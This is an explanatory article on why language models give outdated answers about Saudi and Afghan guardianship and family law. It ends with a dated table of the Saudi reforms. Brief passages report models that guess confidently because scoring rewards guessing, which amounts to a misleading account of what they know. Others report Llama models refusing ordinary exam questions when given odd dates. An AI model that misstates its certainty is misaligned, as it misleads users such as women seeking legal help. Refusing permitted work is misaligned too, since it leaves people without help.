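# Outdated language-model knowledge of personal status and guardianship laws

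## Personal status law, male guardianship and training cutoffs

Personal status law is the law of marriage, divorce, custody, guardianship and inheritance. Language models learn it from text that ends at a cutoff date, but governments, including those in Riyadh and Kabul, have kept changing it. Suppose a Saudi woman of 23 asks an assistant whether she needs her father's permission to get a passport. The right answer was yes until August 2019 and has been no since then. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that only people under 21, male or female, still need a guardian's consent. A model that answers from older text will tell her she needs permission from her father, who may be the person she is trying to get away from.

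### What personal status law covers

The Saudi code of 2022 gives a fair idea of the field. The Bureau of Experts at the Council of Ministers' *Family Law* (2022), the official English translation, runs to 252 articles. They start with betrothal and dowry, go on through maintenance, paternity, divorce and custody, and end with wills and the shares of heirs. The translators chose the title "Family Law" where almost everyone else writes "Personal Status Law", so a search for one name can miss the other. (The Arabic text governs in any case.)

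Personal status law often comes from religious law, and in some countries each religious community has its own. Lebanon has fifteen separate bodies of personal status law for eighteen recognised communities, so it has no single rule on custody. Saudi Arabia has one code for the whole country, but some of its rules still depend on a person's religion. Article 26, for instance, bars a Muslim woman from marrying a non-Muslim man, while a Muslim man may marry a Christian or Jewish woman.

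The passport rule is in the regulations under a different statute, the Travel Documents Law, rather than in this code. Much of what people mean by male guardianship likewise lies outside personal status law, and someone who reads only the family code will miss it.

### What a guardian may decide

A guardian (*wali* in Arabic) has legal authority over a child or over someone the law treats as unable to act alone. According to Human Rights Watch's *Trapped* (2023), which compares 20 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, in many places only a man, usually the father, can be a guardian, and officials may treat a husband as his wife's guardian. Male guardianship is such a man's legal authority over certain decisions of a woman, even when she is an adult. These decisions vary by country.

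Article 13 of the Saudi code makes the guardian's acceptance a condition of a valid marriage contract, and Article 17 ranks the men who may act as guardian, from the father down to the judge. The guardian may not marry a woman off without her consent. If he blocks her marriage to an eligible man whom she accepts, Article 20 lets a court take over his role at her request. So the woman of 23 who can collect her own passport still cannot marry without a guardian, or a court in his place. Other countries have different rules. Tunisia dropped the guardian requirement for adult women in its 1956 code, Morocco made the guardian optional in 2004, and Egypt keeps the guardian but lets a woman contest his refusal in court.

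When Human Rights Watch compared the 20 countries in July 2023, most did not require women to have a guardian's permission to travel, but Iran and Qatar did. An Iranian wife needed her husband's permission to get a passport, and an unmarried Qatari woman under 25 needed her guardian's permission to leave the country. The Qatari requirement came from interior ministry rules with no basis in statute, so reading Qatar's laws would not have revealed it.

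Even where a woman doesn't need permission to travel, a relative may still be able to stop her. Human Rights Watch lists Saudi Arabia among the places where a male guardian can have the authorities ban a woman from travelling, either through a court order or by notifying them. Correctly telling a woman that she doesn't need her guardian's permission can therefore badly mislead her if she meant to ask whether he can stop her.

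For children, "guardian" has a different meaning. Guardianship is the authority to decide about a child's schooling, money, health and travel, while custody is the child's daily care. When Saudi parents separate, custody goes first to the mother (Article 127), but the guardian is the father or a person the court designates (Article 137). Article 129 limits travel abroad with the child to 90 days a year unless the other parent agrees. In a December 2022 critique of the code, Amnesty International describes this as a limit on mothers, but in the official translation it applies to whichever parent has custody. That will usually be the mother, but a father with custody who relied on Amnesty's summary would wrongly conclude that the limit did not apply to him.

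### Judges' law and written codes

Before 2022 Saudi Arabia had no personal status code, meaning a written law with numbered articles that courts must apply to family matters. The first article of the *Law of Procedure Before Shari'ah Courts* (2000) required judges to apply Sharia directly, in accordance with the Qur'an and the Sunnah (the example of the Prophet), together with any state laws that did not conflict with them. Polok and Abbasi write on a London School of Economics blog that judges therefore decided family matters case by case, at their own discretion.

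Whether the Saudi code improved women's position is disputed. Polok and Abbasi think that on balance it did, because it narrows the judge's discretion and lets anyone look up the rule. Amnesty International objects that it turned informal guardianship practices into law. The code clearly makes rules easier to date, since a written article has a text and a date when it took effect. When judges gradually change their approach to uncodified law, no journal announces the change, so one can only say what courts tended to do in a certain period.

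The code still leaves judges some discretion. Where it has no specific provision, judges must apply the Sharia provisions most consistent with it under Article 251. Under Article 55, a wife loses maintenance if she refuses to live in the marital home "without a legitimate excuse", and Amnesty International criticizes the law for not defining a legitimate reason. An assistant could therefore quote Article 55 accurately and still be unable to tell a woman what a court would do if she left.

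### From draft to court practice

A written rule passes through several stages, each with its own date because a different body controls each one. Officials draft the law, a cabinet or parliament enacts it, and the government publishes it in the official gazette. It then enters into force, often after an interval that gives courts and the public time to prepare. A ministry writes implementing regulations that set out how to apply it. Finally, judges and clerks begin to act on it.

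The Saudi code went through all of these stages. Saudi Gazette (2025), a Saudi newspaper, traces it to a reform programme that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman announced in February 2021. For the next year, the plan had no legal force. Naar (2022), in *Saudi Arabia's new personal status law to come into effect*, reported that the law passed on 8 March 2022 and would take effect 90 days after publication. The royal decree is dated 9 March.

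The 90-day period ran from the law's publication in the gazette, which came after 8 March, so counting from 8 March gives a date that is too early, 6 June. The law firm Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Focus* gives 17 June 2022 as the day of entry into force, while Polok and Abbasi give 18 June. "June 2022" is precise enough for most purposes, but finding the exact day requires counting from the gazette date. The wait for publication can be longer than this. The procedure law of 2000, for example, was decreed on 19 August and published on 15 September. Publication also does not always make clear when a law takes effect. When the gazette carried the Saudi travel reform of 2019, The Christian Science Monitor's *New law allows Saudi women to travel without male consent* noted that it was not immediately clear whether the new rules already applied.

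Implementing regulations can come years after the law itself. Article 9 of the Saudi code lets a court authorise a marriage under the age of 18 and leaves the procedure to regulations. According to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia implements new personal status regulations* (2025), the 41-article regulations took effect on 21 February 2025, some 32 months after the code. There was a similar gap in the United Arab Emirates, where the Ministry of Justice's *The Federal Judicial Council Introduces Five New Regulatory Decisions* (2025) announced the rules for applying a 2024 personal status law in November 2025. A description of either law from its first year may be accurate about the articles but omit how an office or court now handles them.

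Changes in practice have no official date. Human Rights Watch confirmed with users that on 21 August 2019, three days after the interior minister amended the passport regulations, the Saudi government's Absher app still let guardians approve or refuse a woman's travel. Such gaps can last much longer. Legal experts surveyed by the World Bank (2026) judged that laws on women's economic opportunity are, on average, only half enforced. That estimate is worldwide and covers a wider group of laws, so it doesn't measure enforcement for Saudi passports or Iraqi divorces, but it is reason enough to distinguish what the law allows from what officials allow in practice.

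Article 248 applies the Saudi code to any lawsuit that had no final judgment on the day the code took effect, and Article 249 leaves earlier judgments standing. A divorce suit filed in April 2022 could therefore begin under uncodified law and end under the code. Under Article 247, the code counts periods by the Hijri calendar, so a parent who has "one year" to claim custody has about eleven days less than a Gregorian year.

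### How a model acquires facts, and when it stops

Training adjusts the numbers that make up a language model, step by step, so that it gets better at predicting the next word of its training text. The model learns facts through the same process. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining? (2024)* describes this as a series of small rises in probability, one each time the text presents the fact, with forgetting in between. A sentence about Saudi women needing permission to travel and a sentence about the reform shift the model slightly in opposite directions, but training does not label one as the old rule and the other as the new one. Models also do poorly on facts that appear rarely in the text, and a 41-article regulation probably gets far less coverage than the code it implements.

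A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Developers publish these dates. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for all its current models, and OpenAI's *Compare models* gives 18 May and 1 June 2026 for its two latest. Even these models' training data therefore lacks about half a year of decrees. Many products also run on older or cheaper models. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the reference page for that model, still listed it beside Claude Haiku 4.5, whose cutoff is February 2025, the month the Saudi regulations took effect.

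A cutoff is also less sharp than a single date implies. Anthropic gives February 2025 as Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge cutoff, the point up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the training data runs to July 2025. The training data includes some text from the months in between, but perhaps not much.

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) estimated the cutoffs of a range of models by asking them 1,713 questions about news events of 2021 to 2025 and looking for the dates at which the answers suddenly got worse. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the drop came in September 2023, although the declared cutoff was July 2024 and the model's own answer was September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4 had a first drop in February 2023, almost two years before its declared cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model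 Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may also have knowledge from a few months after its stated cutoff. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave better, but a declared cutoff is still only a rough guide, and a model's own account of its cutoff is very unreliable.

When a law changes after the cutoff, the model has only the old version. In an example from workplace safety, Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, which has a probable cutoff of October 2023, about a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood. Its answer relied on older, laxer American standards and expressed no uncertainty, although the European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024.

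A model can give an outdated answer even when the change happened well before its training cutoff. Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 on 1 July 2025, and Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, found at least 20 models that had learned of the merger. When asked which province an old address is in, with no date given, 14 of those 20 named the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding a date to the question restored the new answer, in the best cases every time. The Saudi passport rule changed years before the cutoff of any model now on sale, so a wrong answer to the 23-year-old woman would also be a failure to use what the model had learned.

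So far we have discussed answers that a model gives from what it stored in training, which papers call parametric knowledge. The alternative is retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation, in which documents are fetched when the question is asked and given to the model to answer from. OpenAI recommends web search and file search to bridge the gap between a model's cutoff and the present. Retrieval makes a rule from last week available, but the model or the software around it must first detect that a search is needed. Pęzik and colleagues point out that models can miss this when a question depends on time only implicitly. For example, the answer to "Do I need my father's permission for a passport?" depends on current law, but the question doesn't mention time. The search may also return a page from 2018 that was correct then but is now out of date.

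An assistant that answers such questions has to give the rule that applies to the person on the relevant date and state the basis for its answer. For the 23-year-old woman, the answer depends on her nationality, her age, the date she plans to apply and the passport regulations as amended in August 2019. For her sister, who is in court over a marriage contract from 2021, the relevant law would be the family code. Under Article 248, her answer depends on whether a judge had given a final ruling before June 2022.

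## Why a model states a superseded rule with confidence

If an assistant gives a woman the pre-2019 Saudi passport rule, she cannot tell from the answer what caused the error. The model's training data may have omitted the reform, or included it along with far more text about the old rule. The model may have treated the year its data ends as the current year, or training may have taught it to answer when it should have expressed uncertainty. These causes call for different remedies, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

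### When the law changes after the cutoff

A model whose training data does not include a reform can only give the old rule. Many models decline questions about events after their cutoff, so it is less clear why a model gives the old rule without a warning. Pęzik and colleagues told each model to write "I don't know" when it did not know the answer, and counted how often it declined questions about news from after the last sharp drop in its scores.

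| Model | Declared cutoff | Sharp drops in score | Later questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |

The models differ widely, but even the 95% figure gives little assurance about law. Older training data contains nothing about who was shot outside a New York hotel in December 2024, so a model trained on it has no answer to give. But the same data covers a guardian's consent at length, so the model answers a question about it with the old rule.

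*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether signs of doubt reveal outdated answers. It took 1,342 facts with dated histories, such as who heads a government or coaches a team, and marked which had changed after each of six models' cutoffs. Llama 2, with a cutoff of September 2022, named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, when Josh Shapiro held the office. The paper then measured how well existing methods that look for uncertainty, inconsistency or signs of error separated changed facts from unchanged ones. The methods scored between 0.49 and 0.56, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

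A classifier that Elbadry and colleagues trained on the models' internal activations did much better, at 0.80 to 0.93. The changes happened after the models' training ended, so the classifier presumably picks up signs that a post was due to change hands. When only a fifth of the answers could be checked against an outside source, it caught 63% of the outdated facts, while a simple measure of the model's uncertainty caught 45%. A model's activations can therefore contain evidence that a fact is outdated even when its answer gives no sign of this.

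It is doubtful how far this carries over to law. Football coaches and heads of government change often, sometimes on a schedule, but a guardianship rule can last for decades until a single decree ends it. The six models are also small and have cutoffs no later than June 2024. It seems safer to generalise the negative finding that a confident tone is no evidence that a rule is still in force.

### When older text outweighs the reform

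Llama 2 also named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. Tuchel had left the club before the model's training data ended, so the lack of later data does not explain the error.

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of how this happens. It distinguishes a model's reported cutoff from its effective cutoff for a particular resource, which is the date of the version that the model matches best. To find the effective cutoff, the researchers collected monthly copies of 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They then identified the month whose copies gave the model the lowest perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the text.

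RedPajama, an open model whose training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, best matches Wikipedia as it stood in the middle of 2019. When Cheng and colleagues searched the training data, they found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in it were versions from before 2023. Most of these came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use heavily. A crawl from 2023 contains many pages that nobody has updated since 2016. Developers filter out duplicates, but the filters miss copies that differ only in small ways, such as the numbering of the citations. One dataset's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site, but old Wikipedia text still got in through other sites that had copied it.

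The Pile, an older dataset, includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times by design, and models trained on it had effective cutoffs that matched March 2020 almost exactly. A model trained on the same data without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff. This comparison is close to an experiment, and it suggests that the number of copies matters. A developer can therefore repeat recent text to make a model's knowledge more current.

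Later work has found the same gap in newer models, and a wider one. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, repeated the perplexity test on models with a cutoff of December 2023. Llama 3.1 8B matched Wikipedia as it stood in May 2019, and the two OLMo 2 models matched the autumn of 2018, more than five years before their cutoff. (The Wikipedia copies end in April 2023, so the method itself accounts for about eight months of that.)

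The same researchers also tested models by giving them the opening "In 2021 there" and checking whether they continued with "was" or with "is" or "will". In a model's grammar, the current year is the first one for which the present and future forms are more likely than the past. Across 13 models, this year was on average ten months from the true cutoff, compared with 2.7 years for the perplexity method. van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that verb tense is the better guide to when the data ends. That is fair, but it doesn't make the Wikipedia result wrong, because a model can have enough text from 2023 to get its tenses right and still match a 2019 version of a particular article. The version of the article is what matters to someone asking about a passport rule.

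The imbalance can also change during training. OLMo 2's developers trained it first on a large web collection and then on a smaller, more selective one. The year implied by its verb tenses moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller version of the model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. Recent text that comes late in training may therefore influence a model more than its share of the training data would suggest. But tense appears throughout all text, and knowledge of a single legal reform might not improve in the same way.

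The early drops in the table above are uncertain evidence of thin recent coverage. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that they mark separate stages of training, but Claude Sonnet 4, Kimi K2, Gemma 3 27B and two Mistral models all show their first drop in the last two weeks of February 2023. These models come from four companies, which are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same fortnight. A shared cause, such as the web archives or the question set itself, is a likelier explanation.

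None of these measurements concerns family law. Cheng and colleagues name legal texts as a resource that changes often, and they open with the example of a person getting tax advice from a model with an outdated tax code, but they measured Wikipedia and the New York Times. Applying their findings to guardianship law is an inference, but a reasonable one, because years of human rights reports, theses, travel advice and forum posts describe the old Saudi rule in the present tense, and most of them stayed online after August 2019.

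### Reciting Chinese statutes across 13 amendments

The closest legal evidence comes from China. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to recite articles of the Criminal Law, the Criminal Procedure Law and the Civil Procedure Law as they stood on a given date. One question asks for the full text of Article 46 of the Criminal Procedure Law in effect in March 2004. Law students picked articles that had changed substantially, across 13 amendment versions from 2000 to 2025. The score, ROUGE-L, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the correct text the model reproduced in the right order.

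Every model did best on provisions from 2021 and 2022 and worse on older and newer ones. None did well overall. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 63, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 36, and GPT-4o-mini averaged 17.

Fan and colleagues attribute the peak to the training cutoff, which they place around 2021 and 2022, but that can't be right for some of the models. In the news test of Pęzik and colleagues, the scores of DeepSeek-V3.1, the predecessor of V3.2, held up until July 2024. If V3.2 recites the law of 2021 and 2022 best, its peak comes about two years before its training data ends, and the balance of old and new text explains that better than the cutoff. Provisions from 2024 had hardly any time to spread through textbooks, judgments and commentary before the developers collected their data, unlike those from 2022.

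The decline on older provisions matters as much as the decline on newer ones, because courts often have to apply the old rule to facts that predate the new one. Fan and colleagues, who built the test while developing a search system called LegalSearch-R1, describe an inheritance dispute in which a couple made a notarised will in 2002 and an audio-recorded one in 2004, the year both of them died. Under the inheritance law of the time, a recording could not override a notarised will. Since 2021 the Civil Code has let the latest will prevail. The systems that did not filter statutes by date all applied the Civil Code and gave the estate to the wrong heirs. This is only one case, but a Saudi dispute over a marriage contract from 2021 raises the same problem, since the current law is easy to find but is the wrong one to apply.

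The test has a weakness as a measure of staleness because two versions of an article usually share most of their wording. The students could choose an article because its length had changed by more than 20% or because its meaning had clearly changed. In the second case, a model that recites the superseded version word for word can score above 90 while stating the opposite of the current rule. A low score doesn't show whether the model produced an older version, a newer one or a garbled mixture. The scores establish that recall is best for a certain period, but not how often a model would give a client the wrong rule. A model that cannot recite an article may still be able to state roughly what it provides.

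It is also unclear how the result transfers to Gulf family law. Chinese criminal statutes are among the most widely reproduced legal texts in Chinese. Saudi passport regulations are reproduced much less widely, and a user who asks about them in English depends on translations and news reports. There is probably less text about each version of the rules, which would make recall worse throughout and the peak harder to predict.

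### Today's date and the cutoff

To warn that a rule may have changed, a model needs to take account of today's date and its training cutoff, the date its training data ends, and to treat the gap between them as relevant to the question. Many products supply today's date in a hidden instruction. The cutoff is harder to establish because models often misstate their own.

A model that is told the current year may still use verb tenses that imply a different one. van Adrichem and colleagues told models "The current year is ..." for each year from 1900 to 2250. A small OLMo 2 model trained on such instructions then stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verb tenses was right only 1.7% of the time and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Some larger models behaved similarly. Qwen3.5-9B stated the right year every time, but its tenses matched that year in only about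 1% of cases. Qwen3.5-27B's tenses matched in 53% of cases, the highest rate of any model tested.

This suggests that a model can correctly report that it is 2026 and still describe the world of its training data as the present. But most of the 351 years are unrealistic, since a real user needs the model to move forward by one or two years, not back to 1900. The implied year did match for 2029, which is close to the model's own year. The experiment also concerns grammar and included no questions about law.

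*The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports that the standard preamble for Llama models prints a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 directly above today's date. When the experimenters set today's date to certain years, such as 1941, the models began to query the date or refuse ordinary exam questions. In the cases where accuracy fell by ten points or more, between 11% and 52% of answers contained such queries or refusals. Four other model families also have preambles that pair the two dates, but none lost a significant amount of accuracy.

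The Llama models reacted to the two dates, but on questions whose answers didn't depend on the date. The other families were right to ignore the dates on those questions, but the test doesn't show whether they would also ignore them on a question about travel permission. A warning would help a user on the passport question but not on a sum. The Vietnamese test described earlier is somewhat encouraging, because including a date in the question led models that had learned of the merger to give the new province names. But a date can't help with a reform that is missing from the model's training data.

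### Training that rewards a guess

Developers could in principle train models to admit ignorance, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of scoring models encourages them to guess instead. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by declining whenever its guess has any chance of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for declining and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

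One proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1−*t*) points for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero, a model with probability *p* of being right gets an average score of *p* − (1−*p*)·*t*/(1−*t*) for answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, the deduction is nine points, so a model gains by answering only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

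The journal version by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, adds experiments. On a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. The researchers also told four leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, how many points they would lose for an error. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of three and nine points all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered nothing.

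*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that a model's architecture gives it no way to detect that it lacks grounds for an answer, so better scoring can only teach it to imitate caution. That seems too strong, because some models decline more often as the stakes rise. Elbadry and colleagues could also distinguish outdated answers from apparently invented ones using models' internal activations, with scores of 0.89 to 0.99, so the activations contain at least part of the relevant information. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a more modest criticism, that Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentive as causes but do not separate them by experiment. Their analysis therefore can't show how much of the problem a change in scoring would remove.

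Superseded law poses a further difficulty that neither critic raises. The argument about guessing applies to a model that is unsure, but a model can be confident of a superseded rule. Kalai and colleagues show that we should expect errors on facts that appear only once in the training data. If a fifth of all birthdays appear once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The 41-article Saudi regulation of 2025 resembles such a fact. The old passport rule, by contrast, appears many times and used to be true. A model that gives it a probability of 95% will state it even under a threshold of 90%, and will be applying the threshold correctly given that estimate.

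One popular safeguard, which Kalai and colleagues use in their experiments, is to generate two answers and decline if they disagree. This will usually miss a superseded rule, because two answers based on the same outdated knowledge will usually agree. Scoring that rewards honesty should therefore produce more hedges on obscure regulations and fewer invented article numbers, but it will do much less to stop a model from stating a famous rule that no longer applies.

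### Errors towards restriction and towards freedom

Whether an outdated model overstates or understates the restrictions on women depends on which way the law moved. Saudi Arabia loosened its travel rules, so old text overstates the restrictions, as in the passport example. In Afghanistan, the Taliban have tightened the rules since they took power in August 2021, so text from the preceding twenty years describes rights that women can no longer rely on. The mechanism is the same in both countries, but someone who trusts the outdated Afghan rules can arrive at a border or an office where officials apply different ones.

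A model can also overstate a reform. In August 2019 news outlets worldwide reported that Saudi women could travel without a man's consent, and some commentary treated this as the end of male guardianship. The reports were right about passports, but guardians kept their role in marriage, and relatives could still seek a travel ban. A model that learned from that commentary may tell a woman that she can sign her own marriage contract, though the contract would not be valid without her guardian.

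None of the experiments described here measures this error for guardianship, but the findings on memory make it likely. Thousands of pages repeat the headlines, while the exceptions appear in a regulation, a law firm's note or late in a news report. A model learns what recurs and is unreliable on what appears only once or twice, so it would tend to repeat the headline and leave out the exceptions. Unlike staleness, this error gets worse as coverage of the reform grows, and a developer who pushes a model towards recent text could replace one error with the other. Anyone who tests only for outdated restrictions will miss it.

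### Whether newer models solve the problem

A new release with a later training cutoff is more likely to know about legal changes made well before that cutoff, but this helps less with recent changes. The Taliban's Decree No. 18, for example, dates from May 2026. The current Anthropic and OpenAI models have published cutoffs in May and June 2026, most of them after the decree, but their training data can contain at most a few weeks of text about it, alongside decades of writing on Afghan marriage law. Translations, legal analysis and reports on how judges apply a decree tend to appear later, after the cutoff. An older model such as Claude Haiku 4.5 has no information about the decree.

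A later published cutoff also may not mean a later effective cutoff. In the perplexity tests, models with data up to 2020 matched Wikipedia from March 2020. Of five models with data up to the end of 2023, four matched older versions, from 2018 or 2019, and one matched November 2020. These are small open models. Large companies may select their data more carefully, but they don't publish enough about it for an outsider to check.

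*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the name of a Chinese statute and a date, and asked which version was in force. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash, which are older than today's best models but much newer than Llama 3.1, were right about 60% of the time, compared with 13% for Llama 3.1 8B. This is progress, and the 60% may understate it, because the most common mistake was only in the tag that marks the version, which GPT-5.4 often left out. An answer without the tag is incomplete rather than outdated, though a user still couldn't tell which text she was relying on.

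Reasoning before answering did almost nothing to help these two models recall versions on that task. GPT-5.4 went from 60% to 59% and Gemini-3-Flash from 60% to 61%. Some weaker models gained more, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 46% to 58%, but none got past 61%. Reasoning helped the two leading models much more when Li and colleagues named a version and a date and asked whether that version was in force. GPT-5.4 rose from 67% to 91% and Gemini-3-Flash from 64% to 93%. An assistant that is given a rule's text and dates is therefore in a much better position than one that has to remember which rule replaced which.

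## Dating each Saudi guardianship rule from 2019 to 2025

Saudi Arabia is a good country for practising how to date legal rules because its guardianship reforms came in stages: a cabinet decision and a ministerial regulation in 2019, a reported change to court procedure in 2021, the family code in 2022, and a regulation under that code in 2025. Each stage removed or redefined some of a guardian's powers and left others alone. There is therefore no correct date for the end of male guardianship as a whole, though it is possible to date specific changes, such as when a 23-year-old woman could first get a passport without her father's permission.

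### One row per rule

Before reading about any reform, the researcher lists the decisions a woman might need to make in a table, one per row. Each row records the earlier rule, the instrument that changed it, the day the official gazette published that instrument, the day it took effect, and what it left unchanged. The last column is the hardest to fill, because governments rarely announce what they have not changed. If no source supports a date, the cell should be marked "no source found".

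The article numbers below come from the official translation of the code by the Bureau of Experts at the Council of Ministers. Most of the 2019 entries come from two Human Rights Watch reports published that August.

| Rule | Before | Instrument | Gazette date | In effect | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport | Women of any age needed a guardian's permission | Cabinet decision of 31 July 2019; interior minister's regulation of 18 August 2019 | 1 August 2019 (decision); unconfirmed (regulation) | By 20 August 2019 | Under-21s of both sexes need permission |
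| Travel abroad | Women of any age needed a guardian's permission | Interior minister's regulation of 18 August 2019 | Unconfirmed | By 20 August 2019 | A guardian may still seek a court order against travel |
| Registering births and divorces | Fathers or paternal relatives registered births; women could not report a divorce | Cabinet decision of 31 July 2019; code, Articles 90–91 | 1 August 2019; 18 March 2022 | Officials expected late October 2019; June 2022 | The father is the child's default guardian |
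| Living apart from a guardian | Courts could hand an unmarried woman over to her guardian | Reported change to Article 169 of the court procedure law | Unconfirmed | Reported in June 2021 | Guardians can file complaints; wives have a separate duty to live with their husbands |
| Guardian's role in marriage | A guardian concluded the contract, under uncodified law | Code, Articles 13–18 | 18 March 2022 | June 2022 | The requirement itself |
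| Guardian who blocks a marriage | Judges decided case by case | Code, Article 20; 2025 regulation, Articles 12–15 | 18 March 2022; 21 February 2025 | June 2022; 21 February 2025 | The woman has to go to court |
| Custody | Judges decided case by case | Code, Articles 124–135; 2025 regulation, Article 33 | 18 March 2022; 21 February 2025 | June 2022; 21 February 2025 | The father is the child's default guardian |
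| Maintenance and obedience | Judges decided case by case | Code, Articles 42–56 | 18 March 2022 | June 2022 | A wife can lose maintenance by refusing to live with her husband |

### The changes of August 2019

The cabinet decision amended the Travel Documents Law, the Civil Status Law and the Labour Law, and Royal Decree M/134 endorsed it. Human Rights Watch dates the decision 31 July. ESCWA, the United Nations commission for Western Asia, dates the decree 27/11/1440 in the Hijri calendar and converts this to 30 July. That would put the decree a day before the decision it endorsed, so one of these dates is presumably off by a day. The decree number and Hijri date identify the text more reliably than a converted date.

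The cabinet decision allowed "anyone holding Saudi nationality" to obtain a passport and ended the practice of listing wives and unmarried daughters on a man's passport. Human Rights Watch noticed that the decision contained nothing about travel, although Saudi media had immediately reported that women could travel without permission.

The travel rule changed on 18 August, when the interior minister amended the regulations under the Travel Documents Law. The amendment deleted Article 28, which had made a Saudi woman's travel abroad subject to "applicable instructions". Human Rights Watch explains that this phrase was the legal basis for requiring a guardian's permission. Someone who searched the old regulations for the word "guardian" could have missed the requirement.

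The new age limit of 21 for travel has exceptions, which short answers tend to leave out. People under 21 do not need permission if they are married, have a government scholarship to study abroad, or are travelling as employees on an official mission. A model's answer that a married woman of 20 needs her father's permission is therefore wrong, even if the model has learned about the reform.

Officials gave conflicting start dates for the changes. The Saudi embassy in Washington said late August 2019 for the travel documents, while senior officials told The Wall Street Journal late October for the package. On 20 August, the state news agency reported that the passport and civil status departments had begun enforcing the amended travel rules. The Saudi newspaper al-Yaum reported that a thousand women had left through the Eastern Province the day before without a guardian's permission. These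 reports are good evidence that the passport and travel rules were in force by 20 August, but the only evidence for when the birth and divorce rules took effect is the officials' forecast of late October.

Under the amended Civil Status Law, a mother can register her child's birth, and a woman can notify the authorities of a marriage, divorce or death. The amendment also removed wording that required a woman to live with her husband, but Article 56 of the 2022 code obliges a wife to live with him in the marital home unless her marriage contract provides otherwise. A model whose knowledge ends in 2020 could report the deletion correctly and still mislead a wife who is thinking of moving out about her legal position. Even between 2019 and 2022, judges may well have enforced the duty under uncodified law.

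### The reported change of 2021 on living alone

In June 2021 several outlets reported that adult women could live on their own without a guardian's consent. According to Dawn's *Saudi Arabia allows adult women to live independently without male guardian approval* (2021), the authorities had removed paragraph (b) of Article 169 of the Law of Procedure before Sharia Courts. That paragraph provided for handing over an adult single, divorced or widowed woman to her male guardian. Its replacement reportedly gives an adult woman "the right to choose where to live".

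This row has the weakest evidence in the table. Dawn took the story from Gulf News, and TRT World (2021) traced the Gulf News report to a Saudi newspaper, Makkah. The New Arab's *Saudi women can now live without male guardian* (2021) also relies on a Saudi newspaper. These reports may all go back to a single article, and a newspaper article is not a decree or a gazette notice. TRT World, which wrote only that women "may be able to" live alone, also linked the amendment to a court victory by a 32-year-old writer, Mariam al-Otaibi. The reports conflate the two events, although a ruling in one woman's favour differs in scope from an amendment to a statute.

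Dawn and The New Arab also differ on the exception. In Dawn's version, a guardian can report a woman only if he has evidence proving that she committed a crime, while The New Arab's version covers women "suspected" of one. A father who wants to force his daughter home could meet the looser standard with an accusation. Until someone finds the decree's number and text, the entry should stay at "reported in June 2021".

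### What the code of 2022 changed

*The Legal Provisions of Guardianship in Marriage in the Saudi Personal Status Law* (Al-Ajlan, 2025) identifies the code by cabinet decision 429 of 5/8/1443 and Royal Decree M/73 of the following day. A footnote in an Arabic copy of the code, *نظام الأحوال الشخصية السعودي* (2022), gives 18 March as the gazette date and 17 June as the date of entry into force. Adding 90 days to 18 March gives 16 June, so the exact day the code took effect is uncertain, which could matter for a judgment that became final around then.

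The code changed the form of the marriage rule much more than its content. English accounts usually refer to the guardian's "permission", and the official translation of Article 13 has "acceptance", but the Arabic word is *ijab*, which means an offer. Al-Ajlan, who teaches Islamic law at Taibah University in Medina, defines it as the words of whichever contracting party speaks first. Under Article 15, the guardian makes the offer and the husband accepts it. The woman's consent is a separate condition. She does not make a contract that her father then approves, so a letter of permission from him may not be enough.

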